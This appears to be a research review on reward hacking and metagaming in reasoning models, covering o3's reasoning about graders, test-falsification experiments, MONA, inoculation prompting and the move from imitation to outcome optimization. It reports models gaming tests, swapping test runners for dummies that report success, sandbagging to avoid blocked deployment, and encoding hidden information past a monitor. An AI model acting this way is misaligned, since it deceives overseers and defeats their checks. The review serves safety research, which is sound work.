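*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, March 2026) tracks what one model, o3, reasoned about during part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. "Metagaming" here means reasoning about how a task is graded, rewarded or monitored that the task itself does not prompt. In an impossible coding task, for example, the model reasoned about whether hidden tests would detect that it had bypassed the requirements.

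Metagaming became more common during training, both in alignment tests and in hard engineering tasks. The model also began searching its environment for a grader that it assumed was there. In a test where the model could falsify a log, the share of responses with metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. Training had changed what the model reasoned about without making its reasoning much longer. Comparing short and long reasoning would miss this kind of effect.

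The change also depended on incentives. In one test, the model learned that a score above a threshold would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to underperform. Reasoning about being evaluated increased during training in this version, but not in a version where a score *below* the threshold blocked deployment. If training had attached a verbal habit to any mention of evaluation, that habit should have appeared in both.

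Misbehaviour did not reliably increase when the model reasoned more about graders. In a survey that the model could falsify, metagaming rose, but the rate of misaligned actions ended about where it began. Successful reward hacking also stayed very low across all training environments during this period.

That last finding is some evidence against the idea that o3 learned to game because training often rewarded it. METR caught an early version of o3 gaming 30% of its runs on one set of tasks, but OpenAI saw little successful gaming in the stretch of training it examined. Even a low rate could still produce many rewarded exploits. R1-Zero's training graded about 5.3 million responses, and if 0.1% of the responses in a run that size were successful hacks, about 5,300 exploits would be rewarded. Methods like GRPO also give the strongest reinforcement to a lone success on a hard problem. OpenAI's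 figure covers only hacking that its researchers could observe, and only part of o3's training.

Later safety training reduced metagaming much more in the log test than in the impossible coding task. In the coding task it fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the log test it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had stopped reasoning about oversight in the log test or had stopped writing that reasoning down.

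### Gaming that arises within a conversation

The top row of the table covers what deliberation can do in a model that has had no reinforcement learning for reasoning. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini several attempts at a task within one conversation, without changing their weights. After each attempt, the program showed the model its reward and, if the reward was too low, prompted it to reflect on how to do better and try again. The researchers also tested two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini.

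In the main task, the model could get a high reward only by editing a checklist so that unfinished research looked finished. GPT-4o-mini never did this in 10,000 single attempts, but it did in 2% of conversations with feedback. More tries alone cannot explain the difference, because no successes in 10,000 attempts implies a true rate below about 0.03%, and at that rate even ten independent attempts would succeed less than 0.3% of the time. The feedback and reflection must have led the model to the exploit. In the other models, the share of conversations with gaming rose from just above zero to as much as 97%, and the more capable models found the exploit sooner.

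This is good evidence that search during use can find an exploit that the model would otherwise almost never try. The rates are high because honest work could not earn the reward and the model was repeatedly prompted to improve its score. GPT-4o had also already been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, so rewards had already influenced its behavior. In some conversations, the model was trying to help by finishing the checklist after being told it was too late, which is closer to a mistake than to deception.

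A model can also start gaming its score during a conversation when there is no checklist to falsify. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) studied a model that revises its work to please a second model acting as judge. The judge's scores kept rising while the quality, as people would rate it, stagnated or fell. This happened less with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, the opposite of what McKee-Reid and colleagues found. The type of scorer may explain the difference. A stronger model is also a better judge, with fewer errors to exploit, but a fixed reward for a ticked checklist is equally easy to exploit however capable the model is.

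McKee-Reid and colleagues then trained the model on the results of this search. They collected GPT-4o-mini's high-scoring attempts on a series of exploitable tasks, once with feedback between attempts and once with single attempts only, and fine-tuned the model on each set. They then tested it on a new task without feedback. In two of three runs, the model trained on attempts found with feedback occasionally edited its own reward function, while no model trained on single attempts did. The comparison is weak because two of the three single-attempt runs stopped early for lack of successful examples, but it shows AlphaZero's cycle of search and training on a small scale.

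### Instructions and a way out

Remedies applied during use change the model's instructions or options without changing its weights. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues explicitly forbade the exploit in each setting, for example by telling the model not to hard-code test cases. Gaming fell in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Gaming fell almost to zero in the sales setting but much less in the coding problems.

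They also offered a permitted alternative in the three settings with an impossible task. The model could skip the task with the missing description, or give up on a coding problem by entering a command. This sharply reduced gaming in models from OpenAI and xAI, but had no effect on gaming in the others or slightly increased it. In data entry, it brought the gaming rate below 3% for every model except Grok, which was at 7%. On ImpossibleBench, too, a permitted alternative had reduced gaming much more in OpenAI's models than in Claude.

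These results show that much of the gaming depends on what the prompt permits, so a trained model can often avoid it. They don't show that deliberation causes the gaming, since training may have produced a habit of gaming only when the prompt doesn't prohibit it. In practice, prohibitions will probably work less well than they did here, because an operator rarely knows every exploit in advance.

Some remedies for gaming also reduce honest performance. Zhong and colleagues found that allowing several submissions raised gaming by five points but also raised honest success on ordinary software repairs from 80% to 83%. Hiding the tests reduced both gaming and honest success.

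An instruction that works on a finished model may stop working if training rewards breaking it. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, on coding tasks with exploitable tests. Partway through, they added a strong warning against gaming the evaluation. Gaming dropped for a while and then rose again, and the models' reasoning never mentioned the warning.

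### Changing the rewards or the prompts in training

The most direct remedy in training is to stop rewarding exploits. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* experiments with a small model, Qwen3-4B, that could overwrite its own tests. It compares penalizing the exploits a monitor detects, giving them negative reward, and changing the prompt. The best of these kept performance about as high as training without exploits, with no significant rise in gaming. The monitor is their weak point, because an exploit it misses still earns the full reward.

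*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* proposes a remedy that needs no monitor. It aims to stop training from changing how the model represents the task. The method penalizes changes in the probabilities that the model assigns to the prompt's tokens, but leaves the response free to change. Gaming stayed below 3% on three tasks where ordinary training produced rates of up to 100%.

Inoculation prompting asks for the unwanted behaviour during training and removes the request afterwards. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on programs that special-cased their tests, and added to each training prompt an instruction to hard-code the solution. When they left the instruction out after training, the models special-cased much less but had still learned to program. Wichers and colleagues think this is because a model that already complies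 with the instruction has nothing more to learn about special-casing from the examples. Prompts that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally reduced it more afterwards, which supports this explanation.

Some of the protection may simply come from conditionalization, a term *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* uses for a model tying what it learns to the exact prompt used in training. Even an irrelevant prompt can then keep a behaviour from appearing when that prompt is absent, and good behaviour can disappear in the same way. Rewording the prompt from one example to the next reduced this effect.

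Wichers and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, where the examples are fixed. In reinforcement learning, a prompt that requests exploits also changes the responses the model generates, so the model may find exploits sooner. A variant called recontextualization uses one prompt to generate responses and a different one to train on them. Wichers and colleagues cite parallel work by Azarbal and colleagues in which changing prompts during reinforcement learning reduced reward hacking.

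Other experiments use inoculation to limit what else a model learns from gaming, not to prevent the gaming. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on exploitable coding tasks and found that learning to game made them misbehave more widely, such as by sabotaging safety research. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced this spread with Llama 3.3 70B. When a training prompt described gaming as acceptable, the model gamed just as reliably but behaved about as well elsewhere as a model that had never learned to game. The finding is not settled, because Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, found consistent gaming across several open models but much less consistent misalignment, and according to Jose and Stastny, inoculation brought no measurable benefit there.

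Giving the model the same message in advance failed. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. The model came to speak well of reward hacking, but it learned to game faster and ended up more misaligned than a model trained without the documents. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier found that training on documents that merely discuss Claude's tendency to reward hack can raise or lower that tendency. Text about gaming is therefore a further cause that the two-by-two table leaves out. A base model may already have learned from plenty of such text.

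In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested whether teaching a model good values first would make it resist bad rewards. They used documents, example answers and reinforcement learning to train GPT-OSS-20b on a short constitution that included the rule "Never Game an Evaluation". They then trained it on the exploitable coding tasks from Yudelson and Ivanov's work.

This second training raised gaming on ImpossibleBench's algorithm problems from 3% to 38% in the model without the constitution, and the models with the constitution learned to game there too. Continuing to reward them for following the constitution, in about a quarter of each training step, did not help. That part of the training used single-turn conversations, and what the models learned from them did not carry over to coding. On short writing tasks with an exploitable grading rule, which were unlike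 the training tasks, the models with the constitution still gamed about half as often as the model without it.

Deliberation may not act as a safeguard once training has rewarded breaking a rule, as a separate experiment on the same models illustrates. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded the models for answering harmful requests written as mathematics problems. In 92% of the harmful answers that followed, the reasoning contained an argument that the model's rules did not apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for the original model after the same training.

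### Reinforced exploits or a way of reasoning

If reinforcement learning does raise gaming, it could be because exploits earned reward in training and the model now applies them elsewhere. Training could also raise gaming without rewarding any exploits, by strengthening ways of reasoning that tend to lead to them, such as thinking about how the grader works or trying another approach whenever the first one fails. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues say they could not determine which explanation is right. The answer matters to developers because better tests would remove the first cause but not the second.

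Yudelson and Ivanov provide the clearest evidence that reinforcing exploits in training leads models to game other tasks. Their two models found the exploits during training without being told about them. GPT-OSS-120b learned to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Afterwards, both models gamed more on tasks they had never seen, including ImpossibleBench and chess against a strong engine. One new task offered an exploit for obtaining extra processors, but GPT-OSS-120b instead computed results before the timer started.

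But the gaming spread unevenly. The models often tried the first exploit they came up with and then stopped, even when looking through the files would have revealed an easy one. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that training taught the models a set of exploits and a mild tendency to use them, but little of the persistence that a general drive for reward would produce. On that account, the gaming comes mostly from optimization done in training, with some shallow search at inference time. Training also included a slight penalty on length, which may have discouraged exploration.

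EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* supports the same conclusion. Fine-tuning on examples of exploits mostly made models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked to look, with a few exceptions. This resembles sharpening, in that training made gaming more probable.

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a post by Azarbal and colleagues, gives evidence that gaming can come from training. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with one wrong test each and a prompt that encouraged it to special-case that test, which it did 28% of the time. They then fine-tuned the model only on responses whose final answers were honest, with the encouraging prompt removed. On new problems of the same kind, the model special-cased more often than it had before fine-tuning.

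The reasoning before those answers is the likely cause. Half of it mentioned the tests, and about a third stated an intention to pass them. In one example the model considered a workaround for a wrong test but then wrote the correct program, so training reinforced the thought of a workaround along with the answer. A commenter on the same post listed habits that might have a similar effect without any mention of exploits, including creative problem solving, caring about high scores and backtracking. Similar habits make a reasoning model good at its work.

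The experiment shows that this can happen, but not that it explains how today's models behave. Azarbal and colleagues say that, in the form they tested, it almost certainly does not. They used supervised fine-tuning on 146 examples. GPT-4.1 already special-cased often, and training it on the same data reduced special-casing, though by less than ordinary training on honest answers did. They did not train a model on the answers without the reasoning, so they did not directly test whether the reasoning was responsible.

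OpenAI's results for o3 fit this explanation well, since reasoning about graders grew while successful exploits stayed rare. They also fit the first explanation if a model can learn a general lesson from a few rewarded exploits. No study has settled which of the two matters more.

An experiment could separate the effects of training and deliberation by training two copies of a model on the same problems, one with exploitable tests and one with the exploits removed. Both copies and the starting model would then attempt new tasks that can be gamed, at low and high reasoning effort. If the copy trained on sound tests games no more than the starting model, rewarded exploits are the main cause. If it games nearly as much as the other copy, the main cause is the way of reasoning. Golechha and colleagues, and Jose and Stastny, trained control models with the exploits removed, but they measured the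 spread of misalignment, not gaming on new tasks. Only the developers of the leading models could run the full experiment on them, because outsiders have no access to the training tasks and usually see only a summary of the reasoning.

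## How far these models have moved from imitating people towards optimizing outcomes

Pre-training is at one end of a scale from imitating people to optimizing outcomes, and outcome-based reinforcement learning is at the other. Approval training lies between the two, with an overseer (a person or another model) rewarding steps that look useful before anyone knows how they turn out. Most released reasoning models have been trained with some mixture of these, so their place on the scale varies by behaviour.

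### Imitation, approval and outcomes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, order the three by how far ahead training optimizes. Imitating an expert is a "0-step" improvement on that expert, training on approval is a 1-step improvement, and ordinary reinforcement learning optimizes over the whole task. Suppose an expert programmer has three possible next steps in a long project (the numbers are invented):

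| Next step | Chance of success if the expert finishes the job | Chance of success if the model finishes the job |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's usual choice | 60% | 60% |
| An unusual step that the expert can follow | 80% | 80% |
| A step that makes no sense to the expert | 10% | 95% |

A model trained to imitate takes the first step, and one trained on the expert's approval takes the second if the expert judges the chances correctly. Outcome training favours the third, because the model can continue successfully from there. That continuation might be a brilliant idea or a trick that exploits a flaw in the final test, and the expert cannot tell which.

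The three kinds of training also differ in where actions come from and what selects them:

| | Imitation of people | Approval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What proposes actions** | People, in the text they write | The model | The model |
| **What selects them** | The writers' own judgement | An overseer's forecast of how useful each step will be | A check on the final result |
| **When selection takes place** | Before training, as people write | During training, step by step | During training, after the whole attempt |
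| **Horizon** | The next token; any longer planning is copied from people | One step, plus whatever the overseer foresees | The whole response or task |

Selecting among a model's outputs during use can move a system from imitating people towards optimizing outcomes without further training. For example, a base model that only imitates people becomes part of an outcome optimizer when an operator samples several answers from it and keeps the one that does best on a test suite (best-of-n sampling).

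### Demski's argument against o1

In autumn 2024, Abram Demski argued in *o1 is a bad idea* that OpenAI had moved language models in an unsafe direction. His first premise is that imitating people is a relatively safe target. When a user asks GPT-4 for a plan to eliminate cancer, it does not suggest exterminating all biological life, because it has learned roughly what people mean by such a request, without anyone having to define human values formally. Demski accepts that these learned concepts are crude approximations that would fail under strong optimization.

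Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend a stronger version of this premise. They argue that no human has ever taken total control of humanity, and very few who did would then accept human extinction, so a model that did both would be a very poor imitation of a person. The better the training worked, the less likely this would be. One objection is that good prediction requires an internal process that chooses what to think about, and that this process might seize resources to improve its predictions. They reply that such a process would have no reason to believe its choices affect anything outside the computation, because it would never have seen them do so. Their argument concerns an advanced learner trained to imitate people, so it gives less assurance about a base model whose training text includes other models' output.

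The second premise is that rewarding results brings back a problem that imitation had avoided. If training strengthens whatever scores well, the designers have to put everything they care about into the score. The premise is right about the direction of the effect, since training a model to copy good programmers does little to encourage special-casing tests, while rewarding it for passing them does encourage this. But Demski's requirement that the score be "exactly right" is too demanding for today's systems, where a faulty test suite has mostly produced faulty programs.

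His third premise concerns the chain of thought. Before o1, a model's written reasoning helped its answers mainly through its ordinary meaning, because nobody had trained the model to write text that improved its answers in other ways. Outcome training rewards any text that leads to a better answer, so it can improve the reasoning but also strengthen patterns that affect the model and mean nothing to a reader. In principle, the model could develop a private language.

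### The replies

One commenter argued that language models are safe mainly because they are not very capable, are easy to steer with data and receive dense feedback, meaning frequent signals about what they are doing. Dense feedback limits instrumental convergence, the tendency of many different goals to call for the same means, such as money or control. The commenter thought that training with very sparse feedback would be too inefficient to compete. Demski replied that it might work with a reward given only for a complete formal proof, for winning a text-based game, or for correctly predicting a program's output. The two meant different things by "sparse". The commenter had in mind tasks lasting a year or more with no reward along the way, while Demski was comparing human ratings of single replies with winning at chess, and thought o1 was moving towards the kind of feedback chess gives.

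R1-Zero supports Demski here, since one grade per response was enough to train long chains of thought. More frequent grading would not necessarily have kept it closer to imitation. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the condition under which rewards for individual steps preserve the behaviour that is best for the outcome: they must rank the best action above every worse one. Step rewards that meet this condition teach the model to optimize the same outcome, perhaps faster, while those that break it can lead the model to different behaviour. Yang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization*, treat conflict between step rewards and the outcome as a defect, and adjust the step rewards to agree with the outcome. The important distinction for safety is therefore between step rewards that come from an independent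 judgement and those that merely forecast the final score.

Another reply was that o1 still depends on the distribution it learned in pre-training. Backtracking, for example, relies on what the model has learned about which next steps are sensible. Moving far from that distribution takes a lot of data, which is easy to get for mathematical proofs but harder for more ambitious goals. A third commenter expected little harm because o1's training only rewarded answers to questions, and nobody would reward a cancer cure that killed everyone. This was a fair description of o1 as OpenAI had presented it, but developers now also train models to act in terminals and code repositories, where an action can have side effects that the reward does not measure.

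Demski most readily accepted the reply that models like o1 could be safer than the alternative if their written reasoning is faithful, because people could then read how a model reached its answer. He agreed that this was an important direction for research, but doubted some of the proposed methods. Rewarding a chain of thought for being understandable does not help if it reads well but also carries a hidden pattern. Paraphrasing the text during training might remove such patterns, but only if the paraphrases are varied enough and the text cannot steer the program that paraphrases it.

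Later evidence partly supports both sides. In a loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, described below, ordinary sentences about an applicant's finances came to carry hidden information about nationality, which is the kind of loosening Demski feared. On the other side, OpenAI disclosed that graders had accidentally scored chains of thought during some of its reinforcement learning. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examined the evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor, and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Outcome training can separate the text from its meaning, but how far depends on the task and the reward.

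### MONA, an intermediate case

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with everything that follows from it, so it selects the step that maximizes

$$r_i + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j\Big]$$

where $r_i$ is the immediate reward, the sum contains the later rewards, and $\gamma$ is a factor that can give distant rewards less weight. MONA instead maximizes

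$$r^I_i + r^A_i$$

where $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is the overseer's approval, a judgement of how much the step will help later. The model can still learn long plans, but only through steps that the overseer considers useful. Farquhar and colleagues credit Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents with a similar aim.

One of their experiments gave Gemini 1.5 Flash programming problems in two steps. The model first wrote ten tests, which another model graded for correctness but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. It then wrote a program and received a reward for passing its own tests. The test-writing reward had a tenth of the weight of the programming reward. With invented scores, the credit for the first step works out as follows:

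| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted reward for correct tests | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Later reward for the program | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Credit for writing the tests, ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.69 | 1.09 |
| Credit for writing the tests, MONA | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, such as ten tests with the same expected output. Its measured reward was higher than MONA's, but its programs did worse on separate, high-quality tests. Both methods used the same rewards, so the difference came from whether the later reward counted towards the earlier step. (The experimenters had told the model to act as a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, which makes the setting less natural.)

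In a second experiment, the model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then made each decision from the rewritten text alone. Nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewritten text, describing the same finances favourably for one applicant and doubtfully for another. The MONA-trained model scored about as well as it could without using nationality.

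A monitor penalized any mention of nationality, but the model still hid this information in its wording when Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded such mentions. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began. The reward for correct decisions was therefore enough to make the wording signal nationality as well, even without pressure from the monitor.

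The third experiment used a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the results that Farquhar and colleagues released for a neural-network agent, along with a new test in which a trained classifier supplied the approval:

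| Training | Blocked the camera to score twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence on whether learned approval is safe, because an agent that rarely completes the task has had little chance to game it. Heath trained that agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work.

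MONA's protection also disappears if approval depends on what actually happens. In one version of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model finished each task, and its result served as the approval. The model being trained then learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy. Approval methods thus range from overseers asking whether a step would help them finish the task themselves to overseers watching the outcome and copying the reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

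MONA's most important limit for reasoning models is its definition of a step, which Farquhar and colleagues say ends with a reward or a response from the environment. A chain of thought followed by an answer to a mathematics problem is one step, however long it is, so MONA with the usual answer check would be the same as R1-Zero's training. MONA doesn't prevent a model from hard-coding the outputs of visible tests, since a single program can do that. MONA would make a difference for a coding agent that edits files over many turns, where an early edit might weaken a later check. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, because it gives up good strategies that overseers cannot follow, and monitoring can still catch most gaming.

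### Why a few changed tokens can matter

Reinforcement learning leaves most of a base model's choices alone, but the ones it changes can account for the gain in accuracy. The Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, in *Sparse but Critical* (2026), found almost no change at more than 83% of token positions in one trained model and more than 98% in another. Replacing fewer than 30 tokens per response with the base model's choices lowered the second model's AIME 2024 accuracy from about 25% to the base model's 8%. As in the token-replacement experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a few choices strongly affected the rest of the response. A reasoning model's similarity to its base model at most positions therefore doesn't show that it is still mainly an imitator.

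Counting changed tokens also ranks training methods in the wrong order for measuring the move from imitation towards optimizing outcomes. Supervised fine-tuning, which is imitation, changed far more tokens than reinforcement learning did. The count measures how much a model's text has changed, but not whether the changes came from imitating examples or optimizing outcomes.

The KL divergence has a similar weakness as a safeguard. If 2% of a base model's programs use special-casing, a model that writes only such programs has a divergence of $\log 50 \approx 3.9$ nats from it. Over a program of 500 tokens, that is less than 0.008 nats per token. The divergence comes from starting to special-case. Continuing adds little because the base model would have predicted each later token from the text so far.

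Cohen, Bengio and colleagues demonstrated this in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) with a language model that played a teacher and received reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. They capped the model's total divergence from the base model at 20 for a whole conversation. The model used most of that divergence early on to start giving empty replies. After that, further silence was easy to predict and added almost no divergence. The student fell silent too, and each of its empty replies earned a neutral score of 0.5. An automated judge preferred the base model's conversations 89% of the time.

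They also prove a general result for an idealized predictor that considers every computable explanation of its data. Such a predictor cannot rule out that the people it imitates will act normally until something unprecedented happens and then pursue the reward, because that explanation fits all the past data and is only slightly more complicated than the one in which they keep acting normally. A reward-seeking policy can therefore stay close to the predictor while doing things those people would never do. Real networks are far from this ideal, and silence is a mild failure. But the experiment supports the advice of Cohen and colleagues to limit the total divergence over a task, since a low average per token still allows a complete change of behaviour in a long response.

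In the mathematics experiments, the changed tokens led to more correct answers. Training usually promoted a token that was already among the base model's top three. Most of the material in the reasoning therefore comes from the base model, and training on the reward changes the direction the reasoning takes.

### Imitating a reasoning model

A developer can also train a model to copy the chains of thought of an existing reasoning model. This is imitation, because the student learns to predict the next token and no check grades its own attempts. But the text it copies comes from a model whose habits were selected for results, and developers often select again by keeping only the traces that reached a correct answer. If a fifth of the programs that pass the tests are special-cased to them, a fifth of the examples the student learns to copy will be too.

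Cohen and Hutter's safety argument for imitation relies on a good imitation of a person behaving like a person, so it does not carry over to a student trained to imitate a reasoning model. A single round of copying does have one advantage over reinforcement learning, which is that the student does not explore and so cannot discover and reinforce a new exploit during that training. This advantage disappears if the developer repeatedly samples from the student, keeps the outputs that pass, and trains on them. The parity model of Tsilivis and colleagues learned through this repeated cycle.

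Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes how companies train new models on successful answers and reasoning traces from previous ones, sometimes as early as pre-training. It cites experiments in which a student model picked up its teacher's intentions even after the experimenters removed every example of the teacher acting on them. Filtering out gamed answers may therefore leave the inclination to game in the remaining reasoning, as Azarbal and colleagues found with GPT-4o-mini.

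This also complicates proposals to avoid reinforcement learning. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* favours models trained by pure language modelling, and accepts fine-tuning for helpfulness that does not greatly increase their capabilities. A developer could follow the first part of that advice exactly and still pre-train on millions of traces from reasoning models.

### Where to intervene

R1-Zero is close to the outcome end of the scale, because its reward came almost entirely from checking final answers. Training for DeepSeek-R1 and most current models is more mixed. It rewards outcomes in mathematics and code and something closer to approval in conversation, and it also includes imitation of both people and earlier models. Coding agents have moved furthest towards optimizing over long horizons, because one reward can cover many actions.

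When training selects behavior by its results, the reward is the first place to intervene, because the model learns to exploit any gap in it. Better hidden tests address special-casing directly, unlike MONA. For longer tasks, a developer can stop later rewards from crediting earlier steps, or ask overseers to judge each step without seeing the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than overseers can evaluate accurately. A penalty for diverging from the base model is a weaker protection, for the reasons above. Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the usual base model with a cautious imitator that asks for help when it is unsure what a person would do, but nobody yet knows how to build one at a practical cost.

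The training data matter most for habits that a model inherits. A developer who reuses traces as training data needs to check the reasoning as well as the answers, and to know which model wrote the traces and what reward it was trained with. Fixing the reward for the next training run will not remove a habit that the new model has already copied from the traces.

Limits on deliberation affect only the selection that happens while a model is in use. An operator can allow fewer submissions, hide the scorer or give the model a way to stop, and some of these measures reduced gaming considerably in the experiments described earlier. They are most useful against exploits that the model would have to work out from the task itself. A habit learned in training needs little deliberation, so shortening the chain of thought may leave the habit in place while removing the text where a monitor could have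 noticed it.
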